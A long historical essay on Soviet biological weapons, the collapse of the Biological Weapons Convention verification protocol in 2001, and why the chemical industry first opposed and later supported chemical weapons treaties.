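American intelligence may have added to the suspicion. From the mid-1960s the FBI and the US Army used double agents to mislead Soviet scientists about American chemical and biological research. One was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans. After Nixon's announcement, the operation also spread the false claim that the United States was still running a secret offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971 and had it stopped by mid-year.

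Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, argued that the trick had backfired. His *Polyakov's Run* (2000) linked the false reports to a Soviet decision in January 1973 to intensify the work. Ramsay's *Cold War Stories* repeats a report that Garthoff told a Princeton conference in 2001 that the operation may have spurred the Soviet Union to make more lethal agents. The theory is attractive because it supplies a motive at about the right time, but if the last false message went out in mid-1971, the decision came a year and a half later. Garthoff also found a reference to a Soviet decree of August 1967 that called for preparations to match the American programme. The United States did have a programme then, so the Soviet wish to match it did not depend on the false reports.

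Leitenberg testified that the disinformation did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He reached this conclusion after interviewing former members of the Politburo's staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior managers from the weapons programme. According to the slides, no informant had ever heard of it. It also does not appear in the Central Committee papers he obtained in 2006.

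The silence of those papers is weak evidence, because they date from 1986 to 1992 and their writers had little reason to discuss how the programme began. Leitenberg had been less definite in 2012, when he and Zilinskas wrote that Soviet officials' false belief in an American anthrax programme may have led to the "massive expansion" of their own. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of their book, the deception may have reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held. The evidence probably supports no more than that. The false reports would have helped Smirnov argue with doubtful generals, but Ovchinnikov had his own reasons for starting that argument.

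### Opportunity

Institutional interest explains the timing better than fear does. Molecular biology was advancing quickly in the West, Lysenko's influence had faded, and an ambitious scientist had influence with the party leader. In 1971 the promise of molecular biology was still mostly speculative, since American scientists did the founding experiments in genetic engineering in 1972 and 1973. Soviet leaders therefore invested in the technology before anyone knew how useful it would be as a weapon. A government can make such an investment even if it doubts that a weapon is useful now, as a hedge in case it becomes useful later.

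Ovchinnikov's interests do not explain why the leadership agreed to break a treaty for him. Zilinskas names six factors behind the decision, including the good chance of keeping the programme secret. Soviet diplomats had helped to write a treaty without inspectors, and the Soviet Union could veto any investigation in the Security Council. Secrecy was not a motive in itself, but it removed the main reason to hold back, so even a weak motive could be enough. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the country needed Western credit and technology for a while but would continue "massive military programs". Secret germ weapons suited that policy because they would not harm improving relations with the West unless someone found them.

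### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

The program's first serious leak came in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military production plant in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, and the wind carried them over part of the city and six villages outside it. At least 68 people died. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the military closed the plant and moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. American diplomats protested six or seven times under Presidents Carter and Reagan. The Soviet Foreign Ministry replied that the Americans were damaging the convention and ruining relations.

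Many Western scientists were not convinced by the American charges. *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in 1988, called the evidence largely discredited for two accusations: that the Sverdlovsk outbreak came from a weapons plant, and that fungal toxins, which the press called Yellow Rain, had been used as weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Washington was right about Sverdlovsk, but the CISSM slides state that the Soviet Union never produced such toxins. Nine years after the accident, informed outsiders still could not tell the true charge from the doubtful one.

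By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing the destruction of its biological stockpiles, because it expected a separate treaty on chemical weapons, then under negotiation, to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. It set a timetable of 18 months, but the Defence Ministry and Biopreparat repeatedly obtained extensions, and the plan did not cover advanced research. Soviet leaders were prepared to give up the stocks, which inspectors might find, and keep the knowledge and the plants.

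In October 1989 Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. (Zilinskas dates the defection to March, but the other accounts agree on October.) Internal papers in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show how officials reacted. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information about Sverdlovsk with the Americans. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict everything the government had said about never having biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry backed down the next day.

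The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest on 14 May. Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy director of Biopreparat, brought the official reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. By Alibekov's account, Karpov said he knew that "none of what is written here is true". American and British leaders and officials raised the matter as many as 15 times over the next 14 months, and Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Western experts first visited the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious.

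Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and under strong American pressure. Later that year Alibekov defected to the United States, where he took the name Ken Alibek. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he writes that his debriefings gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the programme, which he had served for 17 years. The Russian government has since withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and officially maintains that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

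### Defence that looks like attack

A state can also hedge lawfully by studying germ weapons to defend against them. Nixon publicly limited American research to defence in November 1969. But *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the secret directive that Kissinger signed the same day, also allowed research into offensive aspects of germs where officials needed it to work out what defences the country required. The convention left room for this too, since it does not ban research.

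In *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, published in the New York Times on 4 September 2001, Miller, Engelberg and Broad revealed that the American government had for several years been secretly copying the main steps a state or terrorist would take to build a germ arsenal. The American Prospect's *Sidebar to "The Invisible Enemy"* describes three projects. The Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from parts anyone could buy, to see how easily others could do it. It apparently meant to make only harmless substitutes there. The CIA had built a copy of a Soviet bomblet that it feared was for sale abroad. The Pentagon had also drawn up plans to reproduce a genetically modified Russian strain of anthrax and test the military's vaccine against it.

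The US government defended all of this as legal. A Pentagon spokeswoman said that the country had complied with the convention in every instance (International Information Programs, *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says*, 2001), and a White House spokesman said much the same (RFE/RL, 2001). According to Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, other governments said little, even though the United States had rejected a draft enforcement protocol for the convention a few weeks before.

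The stated purposes were plausible, and the amounts involved were tiny beside the Soviet programme. But a foreign intelligence officer who learned of the projects without the explanation would have seen a modified strain, a production plant and a bomb, which are the main parts of a weapon. The explanation would not have helped much, because Biopreparat also told most of its own staff that they were only working on defence. If people who worked in those laboratories could not officially know what the work was for, a foreign analyst with a few photographs and an informant had little chance of finding out. Secrecy made the American projects look worse, but the government had a respectable reason for it, since publishing the results would have shown others how to build a factory and which strains might defeat the vaccine.

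The scale of a biological programme is the best clue to whether it is meant for weapons, but measuring it requires access to the facilities, and a small programme may still develop the strain and production method that a large one needs.

Lawful research can also encourage other states to hedge. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals wrote in an American journal that the United States had long been working on "genetic weapons". They cited Pentagon budget papers, including one about an antibiotic-resistant strain of plague. By then the Soviet Union was trying to make such strains.

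### The value of a banned weapon

Nixon's advisers judged germ weapons in a world where several countries might have them. Under the treaty, a state that secretly kept the weapons could benefit, because its rivals would have destroyed their own stocks and could not retaliate in kind. Those rivals would also have less reason to prepare for an attack they believed nobody could make, and doctors who saw an unfamiliar strain might assume the outbreak was natural. Zilinskas thinks this prospect of surprise was central to Moscow's military case for the weapons. According to the CISSM slides, the end of the American program gave the Soviet Union a chance to gain a one-sided advantage.

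A ban can lower a weapon's value to states that obey it and raise its value to a state that does not. The gain is limited because a state cannot deter anyone with a weapon it denies having, and a victim that identified the attacker could still reply with nuclear weapons. After 1972 the Soviet Union could benefit from its stockpile only by using it, and its aircraft could not carry it to the mainland United States, the country its generals most feared.

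## Why does the biological convention still have no inspectors?

In 1971 American officials thought a complaint procedure would be enough for weapons of doubtful military use. Twenty years later that looked like a mistake. The Soviet defector Vladimir Pasechnik had told the British about Biopreparat, a secret Soviet biological weapons programme, and UN inspectors were searching Iraq for another hidden programme. Governments spent the next decade trying to add a verification system to the convention. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001, and the parties have still not agreed on a verification system.

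### From an expert study to a draft

Governments had begun with voluntary reports. From 1987, each party promised to send the others yearly information about its relevant laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Many sent nothing, and nobody was responsible for checking the reports that did arrive.

At the 1991 review conference, several states wanted to negotiate something binding. Ward (2004), who was deputy head of the American delegation in the talks that followed, writes in *The BWC Protocol* that the United States refused because it thought no international body could verify compliance. It agreed only to a technical study by government experts, known as VEREX. The experts spent two years on 21 possible measures, including satellite pictures, declarations, interviews and sampling. They found that no single measure could settle whether a country was complying, but that several together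 might help. Ward calls the results vague and inconclusive, while supporters of inspections found them encouraging.

The Clinton administration was more willing and supported a protocol, an additional treaty for the convention's members. It still did not consider the convention verifiable in the American sense, which means being able to catch a significant violation in time to respond. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank sceptical of the project, stressed this point. But the administration thought that more openness might deter some violations.

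In September 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to draft a protocol to the convention. The group worked by consensus, and its mandate included something each bloc wanted. Western governments got measures to promote compliance, Russia got "definitions of terms and objective criteria", and developing countries got a section on Article X, which promises the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) points out that the United States itself proposed a mandatory regime with short-notice, on-site measures covering companies and universities as well as government laboratories.

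The group held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. Its draft grew to 343 pages, with square brackets around the disputed passages. On 30 March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a 218-page compromise.

### What the draft required

| Measure | Tóth's text of 2001 | The convention alone |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Compulsory yearly reports on biodefence and on the most relevant laboratories and plants | Voluntary reports of uneven quality |
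| Transparency visits | Short visits to declared sites chosen at random, at most seven per state each year | None |
| Clarification visits | A visit if letters and a meeting leave a question about a declaration open | None |
| Investigations | Inspectors go to a suspect site, an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak, if the treaty's executive council allows it | Complaint to the Security Council, or a UN investigation if the state concerned invites one |

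Investigations were equivalent to challenge inspections, which one party can demand at short notice when it suspects another. The two kinds of visit were closer to routine inspections, which are planned and involve no accusation.

States would have declared only their most relevant sites. National surveys suggested 30 to 50 such sites in Canada, about 40 in Italy and about 50 in the five Nordic countries together. A visiting team would have had at most four members and stayed at most two days.

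### Too many places to look

Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, announced the rejection in Geneva. His main argument, in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), was that the drafters had copied the chemical convention and that its approach could not work for biology. The ingredients of nerve agents are toxic and corrosive, so only a limited number of plants make them, and those plants are recognisable. Biology has no such set of plants. Mahley said the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of potentially relevant sites, and that the list changed all the time. A treaty could cover only some of these sites, and inspectors could visit only some of those covered. Most visits would also be to countries with large biotechnology industries, which he thought were the least likely to cheat.

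Other American officials had given the technical reasons earlier, at a September 2000 hearing recorded in the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001). Roger Majak of the Commerce Department explained that inspectors at a chemical plant can compare what goes in with what comes out, and the plant must explain any mismatch. This comparison is useless in a biological plant because microbes multiply. Ward adds that a single room may hold enough equipment for a devastating attack, and that a state no longer needs a stockpile, since it can take over a legitimate factory and grow the agent within days.

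Pearson and his colleagues, British academics who had followed the talks closely and wanted the protocol, replied that Mahley should have compared it with the existing convention rather than with a perfect agreement. Under the protocol, a government would have had to declare its main sites and answer questions about them. To cheat, it could then run a secret programme at a declared site and risk a visit, or build a separate site that would be very hard to explain if discovered. Either choice would make cheating riskier. Pearson's group also noted that the United States had itself pushed successfully for fewer sites to be declared.

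This is a fair reply, but their own figures show its limits. They calculated that inspectors would visit 90 of an assumed 2,500 declared sites worldwide each year, or 3.6 per cent, which means they would visit the average site once in 28 years. A cheat could accept that risk. Most of the deterrence would have had to come from investigations, which start only when somebody already has evidence.

Some of the disagreement was about the protocol's purpose. Mahley said a central objective was to uncover illicit activity. Pearson and his colleagues answered that this was not in the group's mandate. They read the mandate correctly, but their answer would hardly reassure a government that wanted to know whether its neighbour was making anthrax.

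### Iraq, and the visits to Russia

By 2001 inspectors had some experience of looking for germ weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave a special commission, UNSCOM, the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. The government admitted only to some military research. Its main production site, Al Hakam, was officially an animal feed factory, and inspectors who visited could not prove otherwise.

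UNSCOM's inspectors made their breakthrough with foreign suppliers' records, which showed that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria. Its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes, and in July 1995 it admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk. The next month Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with these agents. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of the Al Hakam plant in 1996.

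Christopher Shays, who chaired the 2000 hearing, saw Iraq as proof of how easily a government can frustrate inspectors. Iraq is also the best evidence that inspectors can succeed, because they had shown before the defection that its official story was false. But the work took four years in a defeated country under sanctions, and UNSCOM had far greater powers than any state would have accepted in a protocol.

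The American, British and Russian governments tried a more cooperative approach. On the first visits to Soviet institutes, in January 1991, the hosts kept the visitors out of important areas. In September 1992 the three governments signed a joint statement that provided for visits to each other's non-military sites. That November Western experts joined a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute in St Petersburg. The inquiry concluded that nothing improper was going on there at the time, but the Western experts found the inquiry superficial. In 1993 and 1994 they visited four more Russian sites, where the hosts again closed off the suspicious areas. Russia never opened its military laboratories, and by 1996 the three governments had given up on the effort.

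Experienced visitors could tell that something was wrong in Russia, but they could not make anyone explain it. Defectors, intelligence or trade data had also shown visitors to both countries roughly where to look. Neither case is strong evidence about the value of inspecting a randomly chosen vaccine plant in Denmark.

In return, the Russians toured sites from the old American weapons programme in October 1991 and a Pfizer plant in Indiana in February 1994. The choice of plant had some basis, since the US government had built it during the Second World War to make anthrax for bombs. But the visit, which the State Department handled badly, left drug companies much warier of international inspectors.

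### The drug companies

The main American trade group, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), objected to only some of the proposed measures. In *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000), a joint paper by members of PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists, both groups supported yearly declarations and challenge investigations but disagreed about visits without an accusation. The scientists considered such visits essential, while the companies thought the benefit too small to justify the risk to their secrets and reputations.

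Seachrist reports in the newsletter BioWorld that the heads of PhRMA and of the trade groups for biotechnology and animal medicine wrote to the White House in July 1998, after the American delegation circulated a proposal for clarification visits. They called such a visit a "low-hurdle challenge inspection" because a company would get the bad press of an accusation although nobody had produced evidence against it. An industry source complained that some proposals would have required firms to declare their exact number of fermenters, which can change from day to day. Firms also thought random visits were useless, because inspectors would give notice and a cheat could flush the pipes with bleach before they arrived. They preferred a tribunal that would hear one state's evidence against another in secret and, if persuaded, send inspectors within hours.

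That position was coherent, and in one respect demanding, since inspectors who arrive within hours threaten a cheat much more than a team that gives advance notice. It also placed little burden on the companies. Hardly anyone would accuse an American drug firm of making weapons, so nearly all the inspections they supported would have been of other facilities. The chemical industry had taken the opposite position on its own treaty.

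The companies' worry about secrets was real. Majak explained that a chemical firm's secret is often a particular catalyst or technique, which it can keep out of sight. A biotechnology firm's secret may be the organism itself, and anyone who leaves with a few cells can grow more. He therefore ruled out taking samples, the most direct way to find out what has been in a tank. Mahley added that even the size of a plant may reveal a firm's expected sales.

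Supporters of the protocol answered by pointing to practice visits that governments had staged at home. Pearson and his colleagues list eleven between 1996 and 2000, at industrial plants, vaccine makers and two biodefence laboratories, in countries as different as Switzerland and Iran, and report that the risk to secrets was minimal. They also compare the protocol's limit of seven visits a year with the US Food and Drug Administration's 22,000 annual inspections. A visit from a foreign team that may include a competitor's former employee is not quite the same as an FDA inspection, but the burden would certainly have been small.

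Inspections under the chemical convention, in force since 1997, were also going well. An official from the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, told the House hearing about seven American companies that had hosted inspectors. All seven were satisfied that they had protected their secrets, and none had suffered bad publicity. Reported costs ranged from about $6,000 to $107,000. PhRMA declined an invitation to the hearing, and Shays remarked on its "timidity".

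Neither body of experience addresses the firms' other argument, that the visits would not catch anyone. The practice visits took place at cooperative sites that presumably had nothing to hide. A better test would have been to hide something and send a team to look for it. Congress ordered trial inspections in 1999, but in September 2000 the Pentagon was still preparing its first under that law. In CSIS (2004), a Washington research institute's report, over a dozen senior industry scientists drew up detailed plans for trials to test whether inspectors could monitor the convention without exposing trade or defence secrets, but by then there was no protocol to try out.

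The companies did win a good deal in the draft. It included managed access, which lets a host shield unrelated secrets during an inspection. Hosts could take whatever steps they thought necessary to protect confidential information, provided they made every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in another way. PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists jointly wanted American law to go further and leave these decisions to the managers of private sites. Honest firms need this kind of protection, but a dishonest government could use the same rule to deny inspectors access, and could point out that Americans did it too.

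### Biodefence and export controls

Mahley said the United States had the largest biodefence programme of any participant and so had the most to lose. Detailed declarations could show an enemy which diseases American troops had no protection against. The Pentagon planned to spend well over $5 billion on chemical and biological defence between 2002 and 2007.

Pearson and his colleagues replied that the draft did not oblige anyone to declare vulnerabilities, and that other governments with biodefence programmes were content with it. Spain and Australia had held practice visits at their own biodefence facilities. The United States had also insisted that states declare only their larger biodefence sites in full, and Mahley then complained that a cheat could hide work in the undeclared ones.

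That is a strong point, but Washington also had secrets its critics did not yet know about. Six weeks after the rejection, The New York Times revealed the germ factory and the copied bomblet. Inspectors might never have seen these projects, but they gave the Pentagon and the CIA a strong reason to dislike visits. The trade-off between transparency and security was especially awkward here because the secrets concerned the activity the treaty was meant to make visible.

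The last big objection concerned trade. Western countries restrict exports of equipment such as fermenters to states they suspect of seeking biological weapons, and coordinate their lists through an informal club called the Australia Group. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted the protocol to abolish the club and let a panel of experts overrule a refusal to export. Ward explains that to defend its refusal, the exporting state would have had to show that the buyer was breaking the convention, which usually meant handing over secret intelligence and perhaps exposing its source.

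No American government would have accepted that, but Tóth had left it out. Under his text, states would have had to review and, if necessary, tighten their own rules on transfers. On this point Mahley was largely objecting to what other delegations wanted.

### Who ended the talks

Ward argues that the protocol had already failed before Mahley spoke. Russia, which he suspected of still running a weapons programme, wanted to define about a dozen of the convention's terms and to set quantities below which any stock of germs would be legitimate. That would have replaced the general purpose criterion with a threshold that a cheating state could stay under. A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty only because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted to bar evidence from defectors, who had exposed its own programme. Russia and China opposed investigations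 of suspicious outbreaks like the one at Sverdlovsk, and Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on grounds of national security. On 4 May 2001 a group including China, Iran and Pakistan asked to go back to the old bracketed draft.

Ward was defending a government he had served, and he left the delegation in February 2001, before Tóth's text appeared. Other evidence weighs against his account. Pearson and his colleagues count more than 50 states, out of roughly 55 participating, that spoke in July in favor of finishing the protocol on the basis of Tóth's text. Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* cites an official close to the talks who said the United States was the only country not supporting it.

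But by July states risked little by praising the text, because reports had been predicting an American refusal since April. Rissanen (2001), in *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision*, found that Iran and Cuba criticised Washington most harshly, although Iran had said it would accept no protocol without a settlement on trade. The American refusal meant that Iran's position was never tested. Ward notes that China and several developing countries attacked the chairman's text late in the chemical talks, won concessions and let the treaty through. A similar ending was possible in 2001, though far from certain.

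Officials disagreed about whether a different president would have accepted the text. Colin Powell, George W. Bush's secretary of state, said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, said it would have "embraced" the protocol. Testimony from September 2000 mostly supports Harris. Susan Koch of the Defense Department was confident that the American negotiating position protected national security, and Mahley expected to be able to protect company secrets by the time a protocol was in place. Ten months later, he said in Geneva that no amendment could save the text. However, Koch and Mahley had testified about the American position, which Tóth's text met only in part. A willing president would also have needed two-thirds of the Senate, which had attached 28 conditions to the chemical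 convention and voted down the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999.

The change of administration explains why the protocol talks ended in July 2001, and why they ended so bluntly, but it does not explain the years that followed. In December 2009 the Obama administration also refused to return to a binding protocol, saying that it would not achieve "meaningful verification or greater security", as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports in *Obama Bioweapons Strategy Skirts Verification Protocol* (2009). Four administrations in a row doubted that anyone could verify compliance with the convention. Only Clinton's thought a protocol was worth having anyway, and his officials fought over how extensive it should be.

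The technical difficulty probably mattered most. Commercial pressure came second, and much of its effect was indirect. The drug companies did not have a veto, and Washington had refused to negotiate in 1991, before they were much involved. But they and the biodefence agencies pushed for fewer declarations and less intrusive visits. Each concession made the protocol less likely to detect cheating, which gave sceptics a better reason to reject it.

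In 1971, the low perceived military value of biological weapons allowed negotiators to leave inspectors out of the convention, which made inspections harder to add later. Genetic engineering did not yet exist, and few companies had a fortune invested in a single microbe. When governments changed their minds about the danger, they had to ask a much richer and more secretive industry to accept inspections. They also had no stockpiles for inspectors to start with, because no party admitted to having any.

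### The talks since 2001

In October 2001 the U.S. State Department (2001) repeated that nobody could draw up a reasonably limited list of sites to declare. At the review conference that winter, the United States tried to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference was suspended for a year. The parties then met annually to discuss subjects such as national laws and laboratory security, but negotiated nothing binding. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, Dando and Whitby (2025) find it hard to avoid concluding that two decades were wasted.

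In 2022 Russia used the convention's complaint procedure to accuse the United States and Ukraine of running military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. An inspectorate might have settled the matter, or at least produced a report that neutral governments could read.

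That December the parties created a working group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate covers compliance and verification and allows it to propose legally binding measures. The United States joined the consensus after twenty years of refusing to discuss the subject. The members hoped to finish by the end of 2025.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not say what the system would examine or who would run it. Nobody has yet used AI even for the convention's existing reports. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, call ideas like his largely untested and in some cases politically contentious. They suggest more modest uses, such as finding inconsistencies in a state's own declarations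 or unusual patterns in a laboratory's digital records.

Software could help with part of Mahley's problem. Inspectors can't visit tens of thousands of sites, but a program could compare the sites' purchases, publications and staffing and flag unusual ones. UNSCOM did something similar by hand with the growth medium, but it had the suppliers' records and the right to demand an explanation. The convention gives nobody either. A program would also struggle as much as a human analyst to tell biodefence from preparation for an attack, and the companies that feared a two-day visit may be just as unwilling to hand over their data.

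The working group began its December 2026 session in Geneva on the 7th. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, reminded delegates that the convention still lacks a permanent body to assess new science, a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, and any way to verify compliance. Delegates have proposals before them on all three. The group may also have more to cover. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must address threats to agriculture and equipment as well as risks from AI. This would lengthen the list of relevant sites, and the length of that list was already the main objection in 2001.

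The group decides by consensus, so any party can block any of these proposals. In 2009 Russia was still asking for a definition of banned types and quantities, and Iran for an end to export controls. Many developing countries think rich states have not kept their promise to cooperate, and they do not want inspections without that cooperation. The United States now says it wants verification, but it has not reversed its rejection of a protocol like Tóth's. A science body is the least threatening of the three proposals because it would inspect nobody, but a government can still block it to get something else it wants.

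## Why did the chemical industry oppose one treaty and support another?

In the late 1990s, American drug companies tried to limit foreign visits to their plants. By then, American chemical companies had helped write a treaty that let foreign inspectors in, and had lobbied the Senate to approve it. In the 1920s, however, the chemical industry had helped stop the Geneva Protocol in the Senate, although the Protocol banned only the use of gas and required no inspections. In the decades between the two treaties, chemical firms came to see war gas as an embarrassment. The American government still valued the weapon but decided it would be better off if nobody had it.

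### The Protocol in the Senate

In 1922 the Senate unanimously approved a treaty from the Washington Naval Conference that banned gas warfare in almost the same words as the later Geneva Protocol. That treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it. But in 1926 the Senate would not vote on the Protocol.

Much of the difference was due to General Amos Fries, who became chief of the Army's Chemical Warfare Service in 1920. Many Americans wanted to abolish the Service after the First World War. *U.S. Chemical Warfare Service*, a page from an online history exhibit, describes how Fries enlisted the chemical industry and the American Chemical Society, the chemists' professional body, to argue for keeping it. Congress made it a permanent branch of the Army in 1920, and Fries then turned the same allies against the Protocol. Veterans' groups also opposed the Protocol, which a companion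 page, *U.S. Ratification Failure*, finds the most surprising opposition, since many of their members had been through gas attacks. The Protocol's supporters had no comparable organisation.

The companies had a commercial motive as well. American dye makers had grown quickly while the war kept German dyes out of the country, and they wanted tariffs to keep the German products out afterwards. They argued that the nation needed dye plants because it could switch them to making gas in an emergency. A treaty outlawing gas would have weakened that argument.

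In public, opponents said that gas was humane. More than a thousand chemists at the society's meeting in Los Angeles in August 1925 passed resolutions calling the ban a menace to humanity and to American safety, arguing that armies would go back to older forms of butchery. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, opponents often pointed out that a quarter of the soldiers hit by artillery shells had died, compared with 3 per cent of gas casualties. The comparison ignored survivors with ruined lungs and assumed that armies would use gas instead of shells, although they had used both in the war.

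The Foreign Relations Committee backed the Protocol in 1926, but its supporters withdrew it after one day of debate because they expected to lose. President Truman later removed it from the Senate's files along with other dormant treaties. When Nixon resubmitted it in 1970, the obstacle was no longer the chemical industry but his government's claim that it did not cover tear gas and herbicides. By 1971, Time reported, 85 countries had joined, including every other member of NATO. The Senate consented in December 1974, after President Ford's administration promised to restrict the military use of tear gas and herbicides.

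### A bad name

*The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, dates the industry's change in position to the Vietnam War. Students protested hundreds of times when recruiters from Dow Chemical, which made napalm, visited their campuses. Veterans sued the makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with dioxin, and Monsanto's share of the settlement was about $83 million. Military contracts were a small part of a very large business, and firms began to doubt that the money was worth the trouble.

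The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90 per cent of the country's chemical capacity, began to support a global ban on chemical weapons in 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons. The industry no longer made these weapons, so it would lose no business. It expected to get a better treaty by taking part in the talks than by waiting for the result. It also thought that support would look good and opposition would look terrible.

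This was six years before the disaster at Bhopal, in India, so Bhopal cannot have started the change, but it made reputation a much more urgent concern. One night in December 1984, a tank at a Union Carbide plant overheated and released a cloud of methyl isocyanate over the city, killing thousands of people. Newspapers now had pictures of what a toxic cloud did to civilians, and a chemical company was responsible.

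During the Iran-Iraq War, Iraq attacked Iranian troops with mustard and nerve agents, using many ingredients bought from Western companies. One was thiodiglycol, a solvent for ballpoint pen ink that a chemist can turn into mustard agent in a single step, so a firm could contribute to a gas attack by filling an ordinary order. Governments responded with export controls, which meant licences, delays and lost customers even for honest sellers. A treaty that every country had to obey looked better to American firms than strict rules that applied mainly to them.

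In October 1987 the CMA's board adopted a formal policy of working for the treaty, and executives from ten large companies began meeting regularly with American officials. By 1990 some firms were refusing the Army's business altogether. The Army needed thionyl chloride, a common industrial chemical, for a new nerve gas shell, and Occidental Chemical was among the companies that refused to sell it. The government considered forcing a sale but gave up the idea.

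### Writing the inspection rules

In September 1989 Australia hosted a conference in Canberra at which diplomats met representatives of about 95 per cent of the world's chemical capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia pledged to help achieve a chemical weapons ban, and afterwards regularly met the negotiators in Geneva.

The associations' most surprising contribution came in June 1991, when they asked for more inspections. The draft treaty focused on plants that made particular dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in the West. The associations proposed random inspections of any plant in the world that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients. A government that wanted to cheat might well choose an ordinary plant that the draft ignored. The proposal would also have spread the burden to the Western firms' competitors, as the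 associations almost certainly knew.

The American government at first liked the companies' proposal to cover more plants. Then officials realised that it would expose sensitive military sites that made or stored the same chemicals, and they narrowed it. Some developing countries also wanted it narrower, to protect their young industries. The final treaty covered many more plants than the earlier draft but fewer than the companies had asked for. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that American negotiators often spoke of protecting company secrets, although hiding military and intelligence secrets was a much larger problem in the talks.

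The companies worried about their own secrets. Will Carpenter of Monsanto, who led the CMA's work on the treaty, said in January 1989 that "a good treaty means significant losses of information that we consider confidential". He added that many firms had already accepted this. Their support therefore came before most of the safeguards for confidential information, so reputation explains it better than the treaty's wording does.

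Trial inspections showed that the worry about trade secrets was reasonable. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the record of its hearings, quotes a paper by Ray McGuire, a chemist at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory. His colleagues analysed soil and water from just outside buildings that made rocket propellant, and could identify key ingredients of some secret formulas. Samples from outside one chemical plant revealed a batch that had ended at least three weeks earlier. Samples at another plant revealed the product, the intermediate compounds and the chemicals used at each step to make them.

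Traces that last three weeks are very useful to an inspector whose host has had days to clean up, and equally useful to a spy. The negotiators tried to help inspectors without helping spies by limiting the library of compounds that inspectors' instruments could search for and requiring analysis to take place on site unless that left questions open. Kathleen Bailey, another Livermore expert, told the senators that this would not work. Residue stays in the instruments even after cleaning, and she estimated that a company would have to spend $15,000 per inspection to buy the contaminated parts. An inspector could also collect air in a fake ballpoint pen.

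Bailey was probably right that nobody could rule out spying. But companies already faced thieves, bribed employees and hackers, and the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that inspections might add only marginally to the danger. Firms could cover equipment and settle in advance what inspectors would see. The CMA tested the reporting forms and inspection procedures at its members' plants. Frederick Webber, its president, told the committee that the industry's first priority had been to protect confidential information and that the final text did so.

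### A weapon the Pentagon wanted

None of this would have mattered if the American government had insisted on keeping its chemical weapons, as it did for most of the 1980s. In 1969 the Pentagon had defended them while accepting Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. Under Reagan it asked for binary weapons, shells that keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until they mix in flight to form a nerve agent. They were safer to store than the old stock, which was ageing and sometimes leaked. The Senate tied twice in 1983, and Vice-President George Bush broke both ties in favour of production. In 1985 Congress agreed to the new weapons and ordered the destruction of the old ones. Production began in 1987 after an 18-year pause.

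Reagan's government was also proposing a ban, and Bush presented the American draft in Geneva in April 1984. The draft required inspections at any time and in any place, which many diplomats assumed the Soviet Union would never accept. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections in 1987, and the American government then had to decide whether it wanted the treaty it had proposed.

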